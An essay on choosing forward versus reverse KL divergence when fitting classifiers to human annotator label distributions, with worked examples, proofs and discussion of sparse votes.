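# Forward and reverse KL divergence for fitting a model to human label distributions

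## The two KL directions and the problem of fitting human disagreement

Much of machine learning depends on human labels, such as whether a comment is toxic, which animal a photograph shows, or whether one sentence follows from another. People often disagree about the same item, and a model can learn to predict the distribution of their answers instead of a single answer. Training such a model requires a measure of how far its predicted distribution is from the human one. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. It is asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions generally changes its value. The two versions, called forward KL and reverse KL, penalize the same mistake differently.

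### One sentence pair, a hundred answers

In natural language inference, annotators decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) discusses the premise "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again" with the hypothesis "Sir James thinks it's absurd". A nod usually signals agreement, but nothing in the text guarantees that it does here. Of the five people who labelled the pair for its original dataset, MNLI, three chose entailment and two chose neutral. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) later introduced ChaosNLI, a collection of a hundred new labels for each of several thousand items, including this one. For this pair, 63 people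 chose entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction.

Common practice keeps only the majority label, which is entailment for this pair. Another pair in the same collection received 97 votes for entailment and 3 for neutral, and it gets the same label. A model trained on majority labels cannot learn that people are nearly unanimous about one pair and split roughly two to one over the other.

The majority label from a few annotators can also be an unreliable estimate of the majority label from a larger group. Nie and colleagues selected MNLI items on which exactly three of the five original annotators had agreed, along with similar items from SNLI, an older dataset. When they collected a hundred votes per item, the majority label changed for 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. For one SNLI pair, annotators judged whether a woman on a bench wearing headphones is listening to music.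 Three of the original five chose entailment, but 93 of the later hundred chose neutral. If the later hundred represent the population well, five randomly chosen annotators would produce three or more votes for entailment only about three times in a thousand. Either the original votes were a rare draw, of which a large dataset will contain some, or the two groups of annotators understood the task differently.

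### Definitions and a worked example

Let p be the label distribution, the share of the relevant population that would give each of the K labels to an item. Researchers observe p only through the empirical label distribution p̂, the vote shares among the n people who labelled the item. For the Sir James pair, p̂ is (0.63, 0.35, 0.02) with a hundred votes and (0.6, 0.4, 0) with five.

The model's predictive distribution is q. A classifier normally computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, for each label i. The softmax function, qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), then turns these scores into positive probabilities that sum to one. A training target that is a distribution, such as p̂, is called a soft label. A hard label puts all probability on a single class, usually the majority vote.

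Entropy, H(p) = −Σ p log p, measures how spread out a distribution is: zero when everyone agrees, and log K when the votes divide evenly. Logarithms here are natural; some of the literature uses base 2, which makes every figure about 1.44 times larger. The two divergences, in the form that Amos (2026), in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions*, gives for softmax models, are:

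Forward KL: KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

Reverse KL: KL(q‖p) = Σ q log(q/p)

Both divergences are zero when the model distribution q equals the human distribution p, and positive otherwise. Forward KL weights each label's log-ratio by the label's probability under p, while reverse KL weights it by the probability under q.

In rounder numbers, the Sir James split is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). A model that is overconfident in the majority label might predict q = (0.80, 0.19, 0.01).

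| Label | p | q | p log(p/q) | q log(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.1726 | 0.2301 |
| Neutral | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.1370 | −0.0868 |
| Contradiction | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.2303 | −0.0230 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1947 | 0.1203 |

The model gives contradiction a tenth of the probability it should have. Forward KL weights this error by 0.1, and it is the largest term in the sum. Reverse KL weights it by 0.01, and most of the total comes from the model giving entailment too much probability.

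A model that has learned nothing and predicts one third for each label has a forward KL of 0.2007 and a reverse KL of 0.2405. By forward KL, it is about as bad as the overconfident model, but by reverse KL the overconfident model is twice as good. Both measures would rank a model first if it matched the human distribution exactly, but real models are imperfect.

### Ordinary soft-label training is already forward KL

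Most people who train on soft labels never write down a KL divergence. They use cross-entropy, CE(p, q) = −Σ p log q, the standard loss for classifiers. Splitting the logarithm in the forward formula shows how the two relate:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log p − Σ p log q = CE(p, q) − H(p)

So cross-entropy equals forward KL plus the entropy of the human labels. In the worked example, the cross-entropy is 1.0926 and the entropy is 0.8979, so the forward KL is 0.1947, as in the table. The entropy depends only on the human labels, so the same q minimizes both losses. As Amos notes, both also have the same gradient with respect to the logits, q − p. In practice p̂ replaces p, and the identity still holds.

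*Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) presents the same loss as a likelihood, since minimising the divergence from the annotators' distribution means maximising the average log-probability the model gives to their labels. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025), in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, distinguish soft labelling from repeated labelling, in which each vote becomes a separate training example with its own hard label. Averaged over the n votes on one item, the repeated-labelling loss is −Σ p̂ log q, which is again soft-label cross-entropy. The methods differ only in that repeated labelling gives more weight to items with more votes.

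Majority-vote training also minimizes forward KL, because a hard label has zero entropy and its cross-entropy therefore equals the forward KL from a target with all its probability on one class. An experiment that compares soft with hard labels thus changes the target but not the direction. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with small classifiers on top of frozen, pretrained features. On ChaosNLI, soft labels lowered the forward KL to the annotators' distribution from 0.367 to 0.319. They also raised the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy from 0.130 to 0.284, so the model's uncertainty matched human disagreement better, though still loosely. Forward KL fell by 16% on a politeness dataset and by 32% on a set of hard-to-classify images. These results support training on the annotators' full vote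 distribution, but they don't favor forward over reverse KL, since no model in the comparison was trained on reverse KL.

Reverse KL has no equivalent shortcut. It equals −Σ q log p − H(q), where H(q) is the model's entropy and changes with every update. Anyone who wants reverse KL has to choose it deliberately and decide how to handle labels that received no votes, since log p̂ is undefined for them.

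### Whether the votes are signal or error

Fitting a spread of votes closely is a good idea only if the spread reflects more than annotator error. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term human label variation for plausible differences between annotators. These arise when an item is ambiguous, when annotators are unsure or genuinely disagree, or when several answers are correct. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold.

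Vote counts alone do not show whether a split comes from real uncertainty about meaning or from annotator behaviour. Jiang and de Marneffe discuss a second pair, whose premise describes something as sounding convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, North Carolina. The hypothesis is that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing, but the premise does not state whose opinion it is. The votes split 68/27/5, close to the 63/35/2 for the Sir James pair. Jiang and de Marneffe trace the Sir James split to real uncertainty about what a nod means, but they place the Salisbury pair among items where annotators lean towards entailment because the two sentences share so many words. Their taxonomy has ten such sources of disagreement, in three groups: uncertain meaning, loose guidelines and annotator behaviour.

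A legitimate 60/40 split can mean that each reader is about 60% sure of one interpretation, or that six readers in ten are certain of it and the rest are certain of another. The target distribution is the same in both cases.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate annotation errors from real disagreement by having annotators review their own labels. Four annotators labelled 500 ChaosNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label, 1,933 in all. A month or more later, they saw everyone's explanations without names and marked whether each one made sense. They accepted 88.57% of their own. A label counted as an error if no annotator who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it, and 37.6% of the items contained such an error. Removing the errors reduced the average number of distinct labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which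 left much of the variation in place. Earlier annotators had already disagreed on these items, so a random sample of text would probably show fewer errors and less variation.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the distinction into a statistical model. If an item has one true answer, an observed label is that answer plus error from the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing conditions such as fatigue. A model that reproduces p perfectly then also reproduces people's mistakes. For subjective or value-laden tasks, the true answer may itself differ from person to person, in which case those differences belong in the target.

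Researchers tend to prefer the direction that fits their view of disagreement. Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, used soft labels as a side task to help a model predict a single correct label. They expected reverse KL to work better because it would draw the model towards classes on which the annotators might agree. Singh and colleagues hold that the annotators' distribution is the truth where disagreement is legitimate, and conclude that only forward KL is suitable. Both positions are reasonable given their premises. In the worked example, reverse KL penalizes the model only lightly for under-predicting the 10% who chose contradiction. This does little damage if those annotators misread the instructions, but if they had a defensible reading, the light penalty does little to make the model represent it.

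Choosing a KL direction is a crude way to separate real disagreement from annotation error, because neither formula contains any information about why people voted as they did. Each treats ten sincere votes the same as ten misclicks. Where researchers can identify errors, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, removing them from p̂ is more direct.

### The common account: covering and seeking

Forward KL is usually described as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, gives the standard argument. Wherever the target has some probability, forward KL grows without limit as the model's probability there approaches zero, so the model has to cover every peak. In reverse KL, an outcome that the model gives zero probability adds nothing to the sum, so the model can fit one peak and miss the others.

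The picture behind this account comes from problems where the model cannot match its target. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, considered fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. When the two components are identical and far enough apart, minimising reverse KL places the Gaussian on one of them, while minimising forward KL stretches it across both. Minka did not think either compromise was inherently better; the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to preserve.

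Singh and colleagues apply the account directly to votes and write that, for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is lowest at q = (1, 0, 0), the majority label. But a softmax over three labels is far more flexible than a single bell curve, and Amos ties the covering and seeking behaviour to model families that are "not expressive enough" to match the target. The collapse to the majority label therefore needs checking before anyone chooses a loss because of it.

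### Names that do not match

The literature uses several names for these two quantities, and sometimes swaps the letters p and q. Fornaciari and colleagues call KL(p‖q) "standard" or "regular" and KL(q‖p) "inverse", and *Solving Label Variation in Scientific Information Extraction via Multi-Task Learning* (2023) adopts "inverse" from them. For annotators' ratings of emotion in speech, *End-to-End Label Uncertainty Modeling in Speech Emotion Recognition using Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) uses "mean-seeking" and "mode-seeking". The explanation that Fornaciari and colleagues give is also easy to misread. They write that the standard version heavily penalises a model for overestimating classes that few people chose, but in the worked example the largest forward term came from underestimating such a class.

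| Source | Target | Model | Name for KL(target‖model) | Name for KL(model‖target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amos | p | q | forward | reverse |
| Singh and colleagues | p | q | forward | reverse |
| Fornaciari and colleagues | P | Q | standard, regular | inverse |
| Minka | p | q | inclusive | exclusive |
| *TMPO* | q | p | forward | reverse |
| *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* | q | p | soft-label loss | (not used) |
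| *End-to-End Label Uncertainty Modeling in Speech Emotion Recognition using Bayesian Neural Networks* | Y | Ŷ | mean-seeking | mode-seeking |

The swapped letters are more likely to mislead, because KL(q‖p) is reverse KL for Amos and forward KL in *TMPO*. From here on, p is always the human distribution and q the model's, whatever letters a source uses. The safest way to identify an unfamiliar formula is to check which distribution multiplies the logarithm. If it is the human one, the loss is forward KL.

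## What the mathematics says when the label distribution is known exactly

It is easiest to check whether reverse KL drives a model to the majority label when the human distribution p is known exactly, with no sampling error from a small group of annotators. Assume also that every label has nonzero probability under p, so that log p is finite. If a softmax can output any distribution, forward and reverse KL then have the same optimum, q = p. They lead to different models only when something keeps the model from matching p or when training stops early.

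### The shared optimum

The proof rests on one fact about logarithms: log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. For any two distributions a and b that give every label some probability,

−KL(a‖b) = Σ a log(b/a) ≤ Σ a(b/a − 1) = Σ b − Σ a = 0

KL(a‖b) is never negative, and it is zero only if a and b agree on every label. KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) therefore both have a minimum of zero, reached only when q = p. A softmax can reach this minimum by setting each logit zᵢ to log pᵢ.

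For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), reverse KL is 0 at q = p. At q = (1, 0, 0), only the first term of the sum is nonzero, and reverse KL is 1 × log(1/0.6) = 0.51. This contradicts the claim by Singh and colleagues that reverse KL is lowest at (1, 0, 0).

| Model distribution q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the human distribution | 0 | 0 |
| (0.80, 0.19, 0.01), overconfident | 0.19 | 0.12 |
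| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), nothing learned | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| (1, 0, 0), majority label only | infinite | 0.51 |

Predicting only the majority label gives a reverse KL about twice that of a model that has learned nothing. Singh and colleagues' mistake does not affect their experiments, but it invalidates their main argument for using only forward KL.

*TMPO* makes the same mistake when it concludes that a model "can collapse to a single mode without penalty". The dropped labels add nothing to reverse KL, but probabilities sum to one, so the 0.4 the model removes from neutral and contradiction must go to entailment, which raises the entailment term from 0 to 0.51.

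By Pinsker's inequality, no label's probability can be wrong by more than √(KL/2). This holds for both directions of KL, because the distance that the inequality bounds is the same whichever distribution comes first. For example, a model that is 0.4 too high on one label, as (1, 0, 0) is, must have a reverse KL of at least 0.32. *TMPO* also cites the inequality, but presents it as a guarantee that training on reverse KL lacks.

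Reverse KL also has no second minimum where a model could get stuck, at least as a function of q. It equals Σ q log q − Σ q log p. The first term is the negative entropy, which is strictly convex (bowl-shaped), and the second is linear in q, so their difference is strictly convex. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses this split to study a policy that maximizes a reward minus a reverse-KL penalty for leaving a reference distribution. The best policy is unique and gives every action some probability. If all actions earn the same reward, the best policy is the reference distribution, as it is for a classifier whose reference is p.

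Training adjusts the logits, however, and a function that is convex in q need not be convex in the logits. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* that, for both forward and reverse KL, the gradient with respect to the logits is still zero only at q = p.

The collapse claim does hold for a model that can output only hard labels. Its reverse KL is 0.51 for entailment, 1.20 for neutral and 2.30 for contradiction, so the majority label is the best choice, while forward KL is infinite for all three. *CoDMD* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on video generation, proves a general version. If the target is a mixture of components that don't overlap, and the model has to copy exactly one of them, its reverse KL is −log of that component's weight, so it does best by copying the component with the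 largest weight. A softmax classifier isn't restricted in this way, because it can spread probability across labels.

### Items that the model cannot tell apart

A real classifier cannot choose q separately for every item. It must give two sentence pairs the same prediction if it cannot distinguish them, either because the input omits whatever made people answer differently or because the model is too small to detect the difference. Suppose two such items are equally common and have label distributions p₁ and p₂.

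Under forward KL, the only part of the average loss that depends on q is

−Σ ½(p₁ + p₂) log q

The average of the cross-entropies from p₁ and p₂ to a single prediction q equals the cross-entropy to q from their arithmetic mean, a = ½(p₁ + p₂), so the best single prediction is q = a.

Under reverse KL, the average loss is

Σ q log q − Σ q · ½(log p₁ + log p₂) = Σ q log(q/√(p₁p₂))

The geometric means √(p₁p₂) do not generally sum to one. Dividing them by their sum Z gives a proper distribution g, and the loss becomes KL(q‖g) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on q, the best single prediction is q = g, the normalized geometric mean.

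For example, people might be nearly unanimous on one item, (0.98, 0.02), and split on another, (0.4, 0.6). The arithmetic mean, which forward KL gives, is (0.69, 0.31). The geometric means are √(0.98 × 0.4) = 0.626 and √(0.02 × 0.6) = 0.110, which sum to 0.736, so g, the reverse KL prediction, is about (0.85, 0.15). Neither prediction matches either item's distribution, but forward KL preserves the second label's 31% share of all answers to the two items, while reverse KL gives less than half that share.

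The agreement with the overall share extends beyond this example. Softmax classifiers usually have a bias term for each label, a constant added to its logit. Because the forward gradient is q − p, training can settle only when the average predicted share of each label equals its average share in the targets. Reverse KL does not guarantee this. This is a practical reason to prefer forward KL for estimating how often a minority view occurs across a dataset.

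Statisticians call the two means opinion pools, which merge several experts' probabilities into one forecast. The linear pool is the arithmetic mean, and the logarithmic pool is the normalized geometric mean. Abbas (2009), in *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools*, showed that each pool is the best aggregate under one of the two orders of the KL arguments. Heskes (1997), in *Selecting Weighting Factors in Logarithmic Opinion Pools*, used the logarithmic pool to combine the predictions of several neural networks. Here the "experts" are items that the model cannot distinguish.

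The literature on pools is useful here because reverse KL shares a weakness of the logarithmic pool. A single distribution that is close to zero on a label can pull the combined probability close to zero too. If the near-unanimous item moves from (0.98, 0.02) to (0.9999, 0.0001), the arithmetic mean for the second label falls only from 0.31 to 0.30. The geometric mean falls from 0.15 to 0.012, although 60% of people still choose that label on the other item. No ordinary annotation project can measure whether two people in a hundred dissent or one in ten thousand, yet the prediction under reverse KL depends heavily on the difference.

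Forward and reverse KL give almost the same result when no items are near-unanimous. For items with label distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), forward KL gives the arithmetic mean, (0.55, 0.45), and reverse KL gives the normalized geometric mean, (0.555, 0.445). When two items have opposite distributions, such as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), both directions give (0.5, 0.5). "Mode-seeking" is a poor description of reverse KL here, because it discounts labels that have near-zero probability on some items rather than choosing one peak.

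#### Effects on the spread of predictions

*Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) extends the comparison from two identical-looking items to any softmax model that cannot match all its targets. Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. The argument holds equally when human label distributions replace the teacher's probabilities.

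Suppose that forward-KL training has converged, and multiply all the logits by a factor slightly above one. The loss cannot change to first order, because the model is at an optimum. Working out the derivative shows that the average entropy of the predictions must equal their average cross-entropy from the targets. Cross-entropy is the target's entropy plus forward KL, so

average H(q) = average H(p) + average KL(p‖q)

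When a model is trained to convergence on forward KL, its predictions thus have a higher average entropy over the training items than the human label distributions, and the difference is exactly the remaining forward KL. In the example above, the two targets have an average entropy of 0.3855 and the remaining forward KL is 0.2336. Their sum, 0.6191, is the entropy of the prediction (0.69, 0.31).

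Reverse KL has no matching identity. In the example, its prediction has an entropy of 0.421, which is below forward KL's 0.619 but above the human average. Zucchet and Linderman compared the two directions in simulations by training a linear softmax model to match a separate distribution over 64 outcomes for each of up to several thousand contexts, each with a fixed random input. With few contexts, the model could match every target, and the direction of the KL divergence made almost no difference. With more contexts, forward KL always raised the entropy above that of the targets. Reverse KL usually lowered it, but raised it when there were too many contexts or the targets were too diffuse.

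Reverse KL tends to make a model overconfident, as is commonly expected, but it may not when the model is very weak or people disagree a great deal. The result for forward KL is firmer because it is a theorem, but it covers only averages over the training data and assumes that training has converged. A model trained on forward KL can still be overconfident about particular items or about new ones.

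#### A compromise between the two means

The Jeffreys divergence adds the two directions, KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), and so treats them alike. Nielsen and Nock (2007), in *On the Centroids of Symmetrized Bregman Divergences*, studied the single distribution that is closest on average to a set of others, its centroid. They proved that the centroid of the symmetrized divergence is unique and depends on the set only through the two one-sided answers. For label distributions, it is the q that minimizes

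KL(a‖q) + KL(q‖g)

where a and g are the arithmetic and normalized geometric means from before. However many items look alike to the model, two distributions summarize everything that matters.

*On the symmetrical Kullback-Leibler Jeffreys centroids* (2013) solved the problem exactly for values that need not sum to one. Nielsen (2025), in *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications*, gives the version for probabilities:

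qᵢ = aᵢ / W((aᵢ/gᵢ) e^(1+λ))

W is the Lambert function, the inverse of x·eˣ, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For the items (0.98, 0.02) and (0.4, 0.6), λ is about −0.02 and the centroid is about (0.78, 0.22), roughly halfway between the arithmetic and normalized geometric means. The near-unanimous item has less influence on the centroid than on the geometric mean, but the centroid still puts the second label's overall share at 22% instead of the correct 31%, so there is little reason to use it to estimate that share.

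### A restricted output shape

Even when a model has all the information it needs about each item, its output layer may be unable to express the human distribution. This can happen with ratings on a five-point scale, where it seems natural to predict one central value with some scatter around it. A binomial distribution does this with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, giving the rating k + 1 the probability of k successes in four trials, each with success probability θ.

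Suppose people are polarized, with 45% choosing the lowest rating, 45% the highest and the other 10% something in between, so p = (0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45). No binomial distribution has peaks at both ends.

The θ that minimizes forward KL also maximizes the likelihood of the ratings. Apart from terms that do not involve θ, the average log-likelihood is m log θ + (4 − m) log(1 − θ), where m is the mean number of successes. This is highest at θ = m/4. The polarized ratings average to the middle of the scale, so m = 2 and θ = 0.5. Reverse KL is highest at θ = 0.5 and has two equal minima, one near θ = 0 and the other near θ = 1.

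| Model | Probabilities of the five ratings | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial, θ = 0.5 | 0.06, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25, 0.06 | 1.57 | 1.77 |
| Binomial, θ = 0.03 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | 5.87 | 0.70 |
| Binomial, θ = 0.97 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.11, 0.89 | 5.87 | 0.70 |
| Free softmax | 0.45, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04, 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The account of forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking is correct here. Forward KL produces a model that assigns 38% probability to a rating that 2% of people chose. Reverse KL produces a model that describes one camp well and omits the other, and the starting value of θ determines which camp it describes. Neither model seems an acceptable picture of the disagreement.

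Minka's single Gaussian behaves the same way, and *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) shows two local minima under reverse KL in that setting too. Wu and colleagues name two conditions for this behaviour, a single-peaked model and continuous distributions. The second is unnecessary, since the binomial example is discrete. The behaviour depends instead on the model being unable to take the shape of its target.

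Nearly all of the 0.70 reverse loss in the table comes from leaving out one camp. By the formula of Zhang and colleagues, the reverse loss of a model confined to one component is −log of that component's weight, plus the loss from any mismatch within the component. Each camp is half the population, so the first term is −log 0.5, or 0.69. This term is a penalty for missing the other camp, although Zhang and colleagues write that reverse KL never penalizes the absence of other modes. The penalty is finite, whereas forward KL's can grow without limit, and the best-fitting binomial model still incurs it because every binomial that avoids it has a higher total loss.

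A free softmax can output the average of the two end solutions, which puts about 44% on each extreme rating and has a reverse KL of only 0.013. Because reverse KL is convex in the model's distribution, the average of two distributions cannot have a higher reverse KL than the average of their two values, here 0.70, and it must have a lower one if the distributions differ. Two separate minima are therefore impossible as long as the model can output every average of its possible predictions. A softmax with five logits meets this condition, but a binomial does not, since the average of two binomials is not generally a binomial. For polarized ratings, giving the model a free output layer helps more than any choice between forward and reverse KL.

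### The path of training

If the softmax logits are unconstrained, forward and reverse KL give the same fitted distribution after enough training. Training usually stops before that point, and how fast each label's probability changes depends on the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits.

When logit zⱼ rises, log qⱼ rises at the rate 1 − qⱼ and the log-probability of every other label falls at the rate qⱼ. In forward KL only −Σ p log q depends on the model, so its gradient is

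∂KL(p‖q)/∂zⱼ = −pⱼ(1 − qⱼ) + qⱼ(1 − pⱼ) = qⱼ − pⱼ

For reverse KL, the derivative of q log(q/p) with respect to q is log(q/p) + 1. The same change in zⱼ raises qⱼ at the rate qⱼ(1 − qⱼ) and lowers each other qᵢ at the rate qᵢqⱼ. These changes sum to zero, so the 1 drops out, and what remains is

∂KL(q‖p)/∂zⱼ = qⱼ(log(qⱼ/pⱼ) − KL(q‖p))

The second formula also shows why Wu and colleagues found no other stationary point. A softmax probability is never exactly zero, so the gradient can vanish only if log(qⱼ/pⱼ) is the same for every label. Then q is a constant multiple of p, and since both sum to one, they are equal.

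The important difference is the factor qⱼ in the reverse gradient. Suppose people split (0.6, 0.4) and the model gives the minority label a probability of only 0.001. The forward gradient for that label is 0.001 − 0.4, or about −0.40. (A negative gradient means that training raises the logit.) The reverse gradient is 0.001 × (−5.99 − 0.50), or about −0.0065, which is about sixty times smaller. The log-ratio is large in magnitude because the model's probability is far too low, but multiplying it by 0.001 removes most of its effect.

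The gap narrows as the model recovers, so the total delay is smaller than that first comparison suggests. If gradient descent acts directly on the two logits in small steps, raising the minority probability from 0.001 to 0.2 takes about 12 times as many steps under reverse KL as under forward KL, and about 60 times as many from 0.0001. The idea that reverse KL collapses to the majority label is probably closest to the truth for starting points like these. As q approaches (1, 0), the reverse KL gradient approaches zero, so a model that starts near that point can stay there for a long time and appear to have converged, even though it is not at a minimum and its loss is still about 0.5.

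How much the choice of divergence matters therefore depends largely on where training starts. A new classifier typically starts near an even split, and at (0.5, 0.5) the gradients for the minority label are nearly equal, at 0.100 under forward KL and 0.101 under reverse KL. A classifier already trained on majority votes may start with very confident predictions, and reverse KL would then be a poor choice for teaching it about disagreement.

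When the model gives a rare label too much probability, reverse KL instead has the larger gradient. If p is (0.999, 0.001) and the model predicts (0.6, 0.4), the gradient for the rare label is 0.40 under forward KL and 1.56 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore removes excess probability faster than forward KL does, but restores missing probability more slowly. As pⱼ approaches zero, the reverse KL gradient grows without limit, while the forward KL gradient always stays between −1 and 1.

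*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong, Tran and Chen, 2026) treats the factor qⱼ as partly an advantage. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments, and with reverse KL a small student model does not have to match all the improbable ones. That reasoning does not apply well to three or five labels, because there is no long tail to ignore and the least popular label may be the one of interest.

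They also identify an effect that can push a label's probability up when it is already correct. If qⱼ = pⱼ, the log-ratio is zero and the reverse gradient becomes −qⱼ KL(q‖p), which is negative whenever the model is wrong about any other label. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the model gives entailment the correct probability but swaps the other two. The forward gradient for entailment is zero, while the reverse gradient is −0.13, so training on reverse KL raises the entailment logit. If the logits can vary freely, this effect is temporary and q still ends at p. In a model that can never get the other labels right, the upward push persists, which may help explain why Luong and colleagues found students trained on reverse KL to be more confident than their teachers.

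These differences vanish close to the optimum, where both divergences are approximately ½ Σ (q − p)²/p, and Zucchet and Linderman show that their gradients agree to first order. For a target p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a model q = (0.62, 0.29, 0.09), forward KL is 0.00103 and reverse KL is 0.00102. The approximation holds only if the error in each label's probability is small relative to its target, and a low overall divergence does not ensure this. A model may fit the common labels almost perfectly but give a rare label a hundredth of its target probability, and the two gradients still differ greatly for that label.

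Adam, the usual optimizer for neural networks, divides each parameter's updates by the recent size of its gradients, so scaling down the whole loss hardly slows training. Adam would therefore largely compensate if every item's gradient were equally weak. It cannot do so when items share parameters and only some of them have overconfident predictions, because the other items then dominate the summed gradient.

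## What the mathematics says when an item has only a few labels

In practice, researchers don't know p, so they train on p̂, the vote shares of a few annotators, often three to five per item. Forward KL remains correct on average with p̂ in place of p, so a model trained on enough items can still learn p. Reverse KL becomes infinite whenever a label gets no votes. Smoothing makes it finite, but what the model learns then depends on the smoothing constant.

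### Forward KL averages out the sampling noise

When the target is the vote shares p̂, the model affects forward KL only through the cross-entropy, −Σ p̂ log q. This is linear in p̂, so averaging it over every group of annotators who might have labelled the item gives the same result as averaging the vote shares first. If the annotators are a random sample of the population, the vote shares average to p, and the gradient with respect to the logits, q − p̂, averages to q − p. The gradient is therefore unbiased, and by the chain rule the same holds for every parameter of the network.

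Nielsen gives a general identity for the family of divergences that includes KL. Applied to votes, it reads

average KL(p̂‖q) = KL(p‖q) + average KL(p̂‖p)

The last term measures how far vote shares typically fall from p, and no model can reduce it. The best prediction is therefore q = p for any number of votes per item, even one. With fewer votes per item, the model just needs more items.

An experiment on natural language inference fits this prediction. In *Capturing Label Distribution*, Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021) fine-tuned a classifier with cross-entropy on items with 5, 10 or 20 labels each, keeping the total number of labels fixed. The results did not change with the number of labels per item.

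#### Separate labels and majority labels

Repeated labelling, which trains on each annotator's label separately, matches soft-label training when every item has the same number of votes, so it is also unbiased. A model can also train on one randomly drawn label at a time. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew a new label for each image from its vote shares before each pass through the training data. They proved that the expected gradient is the same as with soft labels. They trained both ways on CIFAR-10H, which has 10,000 small photographs with about fifty labels each. On held-out images, the cross-entropy against the annotators' distribution was 0.505 with sampled labels and 0.510 with soft labels, a difference well within the variation between runs.

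Majority labels are biased in this sense. *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) gives the chance that a majority of three annotators is wrong as ρ³ + 3ρ²(1 − ρ), where ρ is the chance that each annotator is wrong. The same formula gives the chance that a minority view wins the vote. If 30% of people hold that view, it wins 22% of the time with three annotators and 16% with five. A model trained on majority labels for many such items would learn 22% or 16% instead of 30%.

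Wei and colleagues conclude that separate labels are better than one aggregated label when annotators are few or often wrong. Their goal is to recover one correct label, and their theorems compare upper bounds on the error. The result therefore supports keeping the separate labels, but it doesn't show how well a model would reproduce their spread.

#### Unequal numbers of votes

When items have different numbers of votes, training on soft labels gives each item equal weight, while training on separate labels gives each vote equal weight. Suppose a model cannot distinguish an item with p = (0.9, 0.1) and three votes from one with p = (0.5, 0.5) and ten votes. On average, it learns to predict 0.30 for the second label from soft labels, but (0.3 + 5)/13, or 0.41, from separate labels. If vote counts are unrelated to disagreement, weighting by votes does not cause this bias, and it reduces the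 noise because p̂ is more reliable for items with more votes.

A different problem arises if a project requests extra votes only when the first few conflict. Suppose that p = (0.7, 0.3) for every item, and that each item gets three votes, plus seven more unless the three agree. The less likely label's share of an item's votes then averages 0.24 instead of 0.30, so soft labels are biased. Counting every vote equally across items gives the correct 0.30, because each vote still has a 30% chance of going to that label. But in a dataset of mixed items, this gives contentious items too much weight because they receive more votes. Collecting the same number of votes for every item avoids both problems.

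### Labels with no votes

Reverse KL contains a term qᵢ log(qᵢ/p̂ᵢ) for each label. A softmax gives every label some probability, so this term is infinite when a label has no votes and p̂ᵢ is zero. The loss is then infinite for every softmax model, including one that predicts p exactly, so it cannot rank models or provide a gradient.

This happens often. With three labels, the chance that at least one gets no votes is

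Σ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ − Σ pᵢⁿ

When an item has three possible labels, the chance that n independent votes miss at least one of them is Σ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ − Σ pᵢⁿ, where pᵢ is the share of people who choose label i. The second sum corrects for unanimous votes, which miss two labels and so are counted twice in the first sum. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the chance is about 89% with three votes, 69% with five and 37% with ten. If only 2% of people choose a label, even a hundred votes have about a 13% chance of missing it.

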